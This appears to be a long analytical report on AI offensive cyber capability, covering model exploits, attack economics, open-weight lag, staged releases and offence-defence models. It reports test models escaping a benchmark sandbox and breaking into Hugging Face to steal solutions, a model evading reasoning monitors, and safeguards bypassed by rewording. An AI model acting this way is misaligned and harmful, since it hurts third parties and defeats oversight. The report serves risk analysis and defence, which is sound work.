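| Campaigns of several weeks | Next on the trend | Coping when passwords, software and staff change | Success on a range that changes for weeks | Detection, and feedback too slow to learn from |
| Thousands of tailored attacks at once | Next on the trend | A strong model without safeguards, and a way to collect the money | One group breaking into hundreds of small firms by different routes in a month | Account checks, limited computing power, shared warnings |
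| Staying hidden from an active security team | Conjecture | Clear progress at evasion | Repeated success against defenders who don't know when to expect an attack | Defenders who vary their methods |
| Physical damage through industrial controls | Conjecture | Knowledge of a particular plant and its safety equipment | Damage to a realistic test plant with its safety equipment running | Mechanical safeguards, manual operation |
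| Breaking the encryption in everyday use | Conjecture | A practical attack at full strength | Anyone breaking a current key or cipher | The mathematics may not allow it |

### Hardened software

GPT-6 Astra has already successfully attacked some very well-defended software. OpenAI's system card for the model describes tests in which company experts supervised Astra as it attacked a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. The experts could check the model's work and keep the test safe, but not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work in parallel).

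After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its exploit to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI gives no price for either exploit, but the browser exploit would have cost very roughly $26,000. This assumes that all 64 subagents worked for the full 41 hours at about $10 an hour each, the rate for Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range. No gang would spend that on Harrow alone, but it could use an exploit for a popular browser on a great many people until the maker fixes the flaw.

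Astra's results on Irregular's tests were less impressive. It solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven challenges at the top level, Elite. It solved 39% of the challenges one level down, so if the Elite challenges were no harder, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven.

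The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Irregular's tests had no internet access, and OpenAI's experts may have given Astra more time and more helpers. In one of Irregular's challenges, Astra took over a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. In OpenAI's longer test, Astra also escaped the sandbox. A successor might therefore need only more persistence to break some of the remaining targets. But OpenAI reports on only one browser and one operating system, and doesn't say how many others Astra tried and failed to break.

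### Products without public source code

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* listed five unknowns about AI and hacking. The first was how well AI would find flaws in commercial software whose source code is secret. That question now has a partial answer. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of part of Mythos Preview's system card, the model could find zero-days in closed-source software and build working exploits for them. In Irregular's tests, Astra took apart the compiled software of an up-to-date phone and found a flaw that let an app change text messages it was only permitted to read.

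Astra's near-perfect score on SRE-Bench supports this too, though a large commercial product may be much harder to understand than the programs in that test. Attackers also need a copy to study. They can buy a phone or an office program, but not the software behind a bank's website. They can probably get a copy of the scheduling software on Harrow's new server by posing as a haulage firm.

### Break-ins that nobody asked for

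In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype on the ExploitGym benchmark, with the models' refusals reduced and the usual misuse filters turned off. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. The models guessed that the AI company Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions, broke in, and took the solutions from its production database.

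*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and some code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened.

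So an AI system can attack a real company without being told to. The circumstances were unusual, though. OpenAI had told the models to pursue advanced exploitation, and they seem to have aimed only for a good score on the test. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incident. A similar attack would be much more alarming if it came from a model with its safeguards on, doing a routine task such as sorting invoices.

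It isn't clear whether more capable successors will do this more often. OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident. It has since added a warning to Astra's system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, for example, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

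Astra is also harder to supervise than Sol. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning. A successor might try to break in less often than today's models but do more damage when it did. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

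### Campaigns of weeks

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan a long attack and recover from setbacks. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about five days on a real network, and attacks lasting several weeks seem like a fairly small advance on that.

A six-week campaign may contain only 40 hours of work, since attackers spend much of their time waiting for somebody to log in or for a suspicious administrator to lose interest. A model with a 40-hour time horizon wouldn't necessarily be good at running such a campaign. Harrow's clerk might change her password in the second week, and the firm might replace its file server in the fourth. The agent would have to notice, work out what access it had lost and find another way in without starting again. The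 published range tests provide little evidence about this ability because their networks don't change over several weeks.

The agents at Hugging Face also averaged one action every 25 seconds, a pace that would make it hard to stay inside a network for six weeks.

### When expert labour stops being scarce

Small firms like Harrow have had some protection because skilled hackers are few and have more valuable targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity". Other attackers rely on generic tools that try the same attacks on everyone.

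Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that AI agents end this protection even if they fail most of the time. Suppose that an attack costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in V when it succeeds. It pays on average if

pV > c, or p > c/V

Suppose a gang could get a $50,000 ransom from a firm like Harrow. An expert who needs 20 hours per attack at $150 an hour costs $3,000, so the gang makes money only if more than 6% of its attacks succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that cost per attack, the gang makes money if more than about one attack in 300 succeeds.

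The effect on scale is even larger. Attacking 10,000 firms by hand, at 20 hours each, would take a hundred experts a year. With AI, at $168 per firm, the attacks would cost about $1.7 million, and if 1% of them succeeded, they would bring in $5 million. A gang with enough computing power could run many of the attacks at the same time.

Agents could also tailor an attack to each victim. Criminals have mostly used ransomware because studying every victim's files took too long. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to read those files and identify what is most valuable. At Harrow, that might be a price list that the firm's largest customer would hate its own rivals to see.

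Zhuo and colleagues made this argument in February 2026, when the best score they could cite on CyberGym was 28.9%. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 83%. Their argument doesn't require models to work alone. Irregular points out that a model can change the economics of hacking by speeding up only the hardest steps while a person directs the rest.

The calculation leaves out some obstacles for attackers. Zero Energy gave the models a foothold inside the network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards, which a criminal would have to get past or avoid by using a weaker open model. Each failed attack also leaves evidence, and a warning from one victim can protect thousands of others if the attacks all work the same way. Agents that vary their methods would weaken that protection, but they can't vary much if all 10,000 firms have the same flaw.

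Even if these costs multiplied the price of an attack by ten, the gang would still need only about a 3% success rate. Mass tailored attacks are therefore among the abilities to expect next, and they don't require a model much better than today's.

### Staying hidden

GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at Irregular's evasion challenges, the only measure that allows a comparison. An ability that has hardly improved between two models can't be treated as the next step in the trend, even if all related abilities are improving. One much better result would be a good reason to reconsider this conclusion.

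Astra's ability to evade monitors that read its reasoning is not the missing evidence, because it is a different skill. A model can learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning without learning which commands would make Harrow's administrator suspicious.

OpenAI took a week to learn that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. But hiding from a trained team that is searching for an intruder is much harder, and no public test has shown a model doing it reliably.

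### Power stations and factories

Industrial equipment often runs on old, poor-quality software, and Schneier on Security predicts that AI will make power grids, pipelines and chemical plants particularly vulnerable. Models can already make substantial progress in simulated attacks, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's Cooling Tower range.

To damage a plant, an attacker who has gotten into the controls also has to know what the pumps and valves do, which combinations are dangerous, and how to stop the safety equipment from shutting the plant down first. Every plant is different, and much of this knowledge is in engineers' heads or in paper manuals. A model that found the plant's engineering files could learn some of it. But a mistake on a real plant may trip an alarm or cause a harmless shutdown, and the attacker may not get a second try.

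A shutdown that leaves a city without water is harmful even if nothing is physically destroyed. Models seem much closer to causing this kind of crude disruption than to carrying out planned physical destruction, and it may need no skill beyond what they have already shown on ordinary networks.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI systems have also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. In July 2026 researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither attack affected any system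 in use. Finding each attack cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, and the researchers mainly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and checked the results.

That November, Google DeepMind announced research into RSA, a method that protects much of the internet's traffic. Digg (2026), in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, reported that AI agents guided by human experts had found two weaknesses within weeks. One lets an attacker get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk.

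An RSA key contains a huge number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can break the key. Typical keys today have 2048 bits, which Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes as out of reach of ordinary computers. The work needed by the best known general method for such machines is roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

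This comes to about 10²⁶ steps for a 1024-bit key and 10³⁵ for a 2048-bit key, so doubling the key length makes factoring about a billion times harder. Even if a bulk method cut the work per key a thousandfold, including for longer keys, a 2048-bit key would still take a million times as much work as a 1024-bit key does without it. The DeepMind result matters only for old equipment that still uses short keys.

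The formula describes the best known method. A successor might discover a fundamentally better method or prove that none exists. We can't predict which from a trend in hacking scores, because a mathematical breakthrough may come without gradual improvement beforehand. Quantum computers are another possible way to break keys. Physics World reports that estimates of the number of physical quantum bits needed to break a 2048-bit key have fallen from tens of millions to 10,000 in several years. AI might help lower that number further, but somebody would still have to build the computer.

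### The developers' own thresholds

The leading AI companies have each written down what level of hacking ability they would consider dangerous. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus on the core thresholds, but the companies still measure different things.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of cyber capability. As Irregular summarises them, a model is "High" if it can build working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions that have real-world effects. It is "Critical" if it can exploit many hardened systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on them, without human help. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too. The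 Hugging Face incident shows why safeguards during development are sensible, because one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI first used its "High" rating in February 2026, for GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution, and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "Critical" for Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model on 3 September with stronger safeguards. The evidence for "many" hardened systems is weaker than the rating suggests, but a company that waited for proof on dozens of products would meanwhile be developing a dangerous model without the necessary protection.

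Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines as the minimum abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The framework also sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn the company before a model reaches one of these levels. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that, for cyberattacks, the company studies how much a model could cut the cost of each step in a major attack.

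Google applied this framework to its next generation of models in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. Later that month it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model, and claimed it had state-of-the-art cybersecurity skills (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026).

Anthropic's thresholds have had less influence on its decisions about hacking, although Irregular considers those in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy comparable with OpenAI's. According to *Section 1*, from the same online summary of the system card, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities, not because the policy required it. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model's cyber capabilities the strongest overall of any model it had released.

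For a firm like Harrow, Google's focus on cost is probably the most useful of these approaches. A model that can't break a hardened browser could fall short of "Critical" and still make it profitable to attack ten thousand poorly defended firms. But Google's framework has a different weakness, which is that when the company decides whether a release is acceptable, it may take into account that other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. That is reasonable for a single release, since the extra risk is small, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

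### Is technical skill what limits attackers?

Sceptics can accept all the test results and still expect less harm than they suggest. On this view, three other things limit serious attacks.

The first is access. Many intruders get in with a stolen password or a bribed employee, and better exploits don't supply either. According to Schneier on Security, attackers are likely to rely more on people and stolen credentials as software improves. The second is intelligence about the target. Harrow's network contains thousands of files, and a thief has to know which ones matter and to whom. The third is organisation. A ransom gang needs people to negotiate the ransom and launder the money, and a government that wants to cut off a rival's electricity has to decide when to do it and what to do next.

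The Hugging Face incident partly answers this. Nobody gave the models access or told them where the solutions were. They found a way in, partly with stolen credentials, and worked out which company was likely to have the solutions. Gathering intelligence and gaining access depend partly on reading, searching and guessing well, and models are improving at all three.

But the models' goal was to find a set of files, which they could recognise on sight. They didn't have to sell anything, avoid arrest or predict how a government would react. A model can write a ransom note, but a gang still needs to receive the money somewhere the police can't easily reach.

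The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for attacks with a political or physical aim, where the attacker needs a particular target at a particular time, and weakest for large-scale theft and extortion. A gang that attacks ten thousand firms doesn't need to know anything about Harrow in advance, and can move on to the next firm if it can't get in.

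## How long before others have the same capability?

A gang that wants to attack ten thousand firms like Harrow Freight needs a model that is good enough and will do what the gang asks. The companies with the best models try to keep such customers out, so the gang's timing depends on when an equally good model becomes available without those companies' controls. Harrow has until then to prepare.

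AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this interval the adaptation buffer. She argues that although training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Breaking into Harrow requires a fixed level of ability, so a capability that only one company can afford today will eventually be available to almost anyone.

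Toner was arguing against people who want to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. A year earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar point, that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

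Toner still favours short delays. She says the buffer can be lengthened by postponing wide availability or by forecasting the capability earlier. Forecasting matters because some defences take longer to put in place than the buffer lasts. If Harrow needs nine months to replace its booking website, and open copies arrive six months after the best closed model, it has to start three months before the closed model exists. Toner admits the buffer may be too short, and that somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

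### Measuring the lag

The open-weight lag is the easiest part of the buffer to measure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) pairs each leading open-weight model with the closed model whose results it matched and counts the months between their releases.

On 70 of AISI's narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. On the simulated network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than the seven-month-old Sonnet 4.5. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

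Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months falls in the middle of AISI's newer range. (It happens to equal the doubling time that Lyptus found for recent models, but the two figures measure different things.)

AISI gives range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also couldn't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they lost track of a long attack. Still, a longer lag on ranges is to be expected because small differences in reliability add up over 32 steps.

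A bigger problem is that GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February 2026, which came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open models would make the same jump as those two.

### The summer and autumn releases

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July, and AISI tested it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten runs, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. But its average run reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice, while those models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. By that measure, Kimi K3 was only as capable as Opus 4.6 had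 been in February.

In August Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83%. CyberGym was nearly saturated by then and could hardly distinguish between the two models, so the score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up.

Anthropic's own researchers thought that GLM-5.3 had caught up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published in late September, said that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has some interest in warning about a free one. Epoch AI's combined index gave a less dramatic result. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put GLM-5.3 at the level of the closed frontier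 6 to 7 months earlier. That figure is easy to misread because the date it implies depends on where the count starts. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview, while counting back from late October, when *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarised the finding as "6-7 months ago", gives about the time of Mythos Preview's launch.

Long attacks remained difficult for GLM-5.3. It completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still Irregular's best result for an open model.

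In the latest measurement, published on 8 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on AISI's new, better protected ranges (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released Kimi in October and its weights in November. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi finished three runs out of ten on the easier network and Mythos 5 finished two, while on a harder version Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 only came close.

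Samples this small can't show that the models are equal. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would finish two or fewer of ten runs about one time in six. But the result fits the earlier ones, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

| Level of capability | First closed model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's results on narrow tasks | February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June | 4 months |
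| Opus 4.5's progress on The Last Ones | November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June | Almost 7 months |
| At least one complete run of The Last Ones | April 2026 | Kimi K3, July | Under 4 months |
| Mythos 5's results on the new ranges | June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October (weights in November) | 4 to 5 months |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None by early December | At least 3 months |

The last row is the most important. If an open model that can solve Zero Energy follows Astra's September 2026 release by 4 to 7 months, it will arrive between January and April 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models during 2027.

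Open models seem to lag a little more in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026. The Decoder connects this with allegations that Chinese developers use distillation, training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. If the American models refuse to answer questions about hacking, distillation provides less training data on it. That would explain the difference, but it is only a guess so far, and a developer such as Z.ai can make up for the missing data by training directly on hacking tasks.

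### What a six-month lag is worth

Suppose that an open copy appears L months after the closed model it matches, and that the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every d months. When the copy appears, the frontier is ahead in task length by a factor of

R = 2^(L/d)

With a lag of 6 months and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, R is 2^1.28, or about 2.4. When the copy can do hacking jobs that take an expert one hour, the best closed model can do jobs that take an expert about 2.4 hours.

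AISI's range of 4 to 7 months gives factors from 1.8 to 2.8. For 2025, lags of 6 to 10 months and the doubling time of eight months that AISI then believed in give 1.7 to 2.4. So a shorter lag doesn't have to mean that the copies are closer in skill, because the frontier may also be moving faster. (The 4.7-month estimate actually goes back to late 2024. If it was already right for 2025, the factor then was 2.4 to 4.4 and the copies really have come closer.)

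A factor of 2.4 is also a smaller advantage than it sounds. On the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, the copy succeeds about 32% of the time on tasks where the frontier model succeeds 50% of the time. A defender with the best model should find more vulnerabilities than an attacker with the copy, but the copy will still succeed at many hard tasks. Toner accepts that frontier models can sometimes help defend against older ones, and treats this as one of several uses of the buffer. This defense works only if the defender has run the search and installed the fixes before the copy arrives.

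### Falling prices

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are also cheaper to run than Opus. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28 on narrow tasks that both always solved.

An attacker can therefore run V4-Pro about 44 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 44 runs would be about 90%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the gain is smaller, but it may still be large enough. Johnson describes tests by the security company XBOW on mid-tier models such as GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says that users can afford to run these models for longer, and that with the extra time they sometimes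 overtake the leading ones. Six months earlier this didn't work, because a cheap model "would just get lost" on a long task.

The cost of building exploits can fall far enough to change who is at risk. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a November experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes showed it where to look, but Firefox has more than 200 million users.

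Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's ranges cost about $42. Three of ten runs succeeded, so if the failed runs cost about as much, the total is around $140 per success. The model refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't have to jailbreak or modify it. The gang with ten thousand targets can now download a strong model without safeguards, which was one of the things it still lacked. However, AISI's networks had no human defenders, and the gang would still have to collect its ransoms.

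### Rivals as well as copies

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it estimated that another developer would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first published results within weeks.

Those early comparisons made GPT-5.5 look closer to Mythos Preview than it was, because they used the weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index later showed a gap of three or four months. In late June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, outperformed even the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was therefore probably about three months, half the lowest estimate Anthropic had given.

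The estimate of "six to 18 months" may instead have referred to the time until the capability was broadly available. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a security executive who read it that way. On that reading, the estimate was only a little too long, if GLM-5.3 really is comparable to Mythos Preview.

If hacking skill comes with general ability, that would explain the short lead, because OpenAI was already training a model of similar general ability. A company should then expect any rival that matches it in programming to roughly match it in hacking too.

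A rival's model doesn't end the buffer the way an open copy does. OpenAI kept strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5, so criminals still had to get past them. But Anthropic could no longer decide alone who got the capability, and the time defenders had to prepare now depended on how careful both companies were.

### Project Glasswing and vetted access

Staged release means giving a model first to people who will use it for defence, and to everybody else later or with more restrictions. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, to make use of the time before others had the same capability. Its launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, whose software or equipment many others depend on. They got Mythos Preview for defensive work, with free credits at first, and agreed to share what they learned. The reasoning is that one fix by Microsoft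 protects millions of customers who aren't in the programme. By Anthropic's count, participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

OpenAI gave broader access to its models. It sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, and through a programme called Trusted Access it gave vetted defenders versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 that refuse fewer requests. Axios reported in May that the company was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and allied countries sign up. OpenAI also started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software.

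The two approaches have since converged. Anthropic now also sells filtered models to the public and offers less restricted ones to approved users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, notes that both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

Even open-weight developers have begun to stage their releases. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a licence that lets anyone use the model. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but Harrow couldn't replace a server in that time. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests, but in simulated tests Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of those techniques worked on Anthropic's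 protected models.

Moonshot says it tried to weaken the model itself by cutting hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. The cut may have reduced the model's ability, but it didn't keep it below the level of the best closed models of June.

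### Is restriction pointless?

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. The attacker carelessly edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. He gave the models only vague instructions and told them the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on.

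Uren thinks that a free model on the attacker's own computer could now do the same, and that governments should focus on securing systems. He is right about ordinary hacking, for which the buffer has already run out. But restricting a new capability can still help. Counting from April, Glasswing's members had nearly five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and they fixed real flaws in that time. They may have had longer on the hardest exploits. An attacker's own computer also may not be able to run GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters and fills 160 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. However, a criminal can rent a server with that much memory.

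Restricting access puts everyone left off the list at a disadvantage. Some open-source developers told Fortune in April that the world would be safer if every defender had Mythos Preview. Z.ai makes the same argument for smaller security teams, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. Hugging Face's experience offers some support for it, since the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

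The critic's point applies to Harrow too. Hugging Face has many people who can run a model, but Harrow would have to hire someone. Glasswing protects the browser and operating system Harrow buys, as long as Harrow installs the updates, but nobody in the programme will check Harrow's booking website. Either Harrow or an attacker could use a cheap open model to check that site for a few dollars, so Harrow gains from open models only if it checks first.

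Open models also remove a source of warning, because AI companies can't see the requests of a gang that runs GLM-5.3 on its own server. Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that these privately run models could transform many parts of the criminal economy at once.

Criminals need time to put a new model to use, which extends the buffer a little. In May, Koch (2026) predicted in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* that most would wait until they could buy AI agents as a packaged service, which he expected to take 18 to 36 months. By November the NCSC was already seeing attackers combine ready-made tools with cheap open models, so that part of the buffer may be shorter than he predicted.

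## What would stronger offence mean for defenders?

Criminals and network defenders will both get stronger models, and the same tool often helps both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that detects vulnerabilities, which may also help attackers find a way in. Which side gains more depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how the resources needed for a successful attack compare with those needed to prevent it. The best guess is that AI helps attackers more at first and later helps defenders of well-maintained software, while neglected systems stay easy targets until somebody replaces or disconnects them.

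*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how much effort they take. These can move in opposite directions. If gangs attack twice as many firms but every firm now has good backups, the total damage may still fall.

### When both sides search harder

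*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who benefits when attackers and defenders both increase their effort. It introduces the question with the example of a border wall. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because an invader can walk round the end. Extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but makes the wall far more than twice as effective. The paper also applies the question to the hunt for software flaws.

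An attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't already found and fixed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the expected number is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where S is the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with, N is the number of flaws in the system, and A and D are the numbers that the attacker and the defender have the capacity to find. The first part of the formula is the attacker's finds, and the rest is the share of flaws that the defender has missed.

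Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker expects 10 × 0.9 = 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker expects 25. If each finds 90, the attacker expects 9 again, and if each finds all 100, none. The attacker does best when the defender has found half the flaws. This is still true if the attacker finds twice as many flaws as the defender, although the attacker then gets 50 zero-days at that point instead of 25.

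The pattern arises because an attacker and a defender who each find a few flaws at random will mostly find different ones. As they find more, their lists overlap, and a flaw on both lists is useless to the attacker because the defender has fixed it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They think missile attacks on a warship are probably an exception, favouring the attacker at every scale, because interceptors sometimes miss and the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them.

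In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by hunting for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. Under the model, he is right if defenders find 5 flaws out of 100, since that lowers the attacker's total by only 5%, but finding 95 would lower it by 95%.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if discoveries are correlated or if extra effort brings diminishing returns. New flaws are a more serious problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders win decisively only if they can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

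### One flaw may be enough

An attacker may not need 25 zero-days to break into Harrow Freight. If one will do, Harrow should care about the chance that at least one usable flaw remains. Suppose its systems have N = 100 flaws. Attackers find any particular flaw with chance p, and defenders have already fixed it with chance q. The chance that attackers have at least one flaw to use is

1 − (1 − p(1 − q))ᴺ

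because p(1 − q) is the chance that attackers find a particular flaw and defenders haven't fixed it.

| Attackers' chance of finding each flaw (p) | Share already fixed (q) | Usable flaws on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 5% | 98% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 50% | 98% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.1 | 10% |

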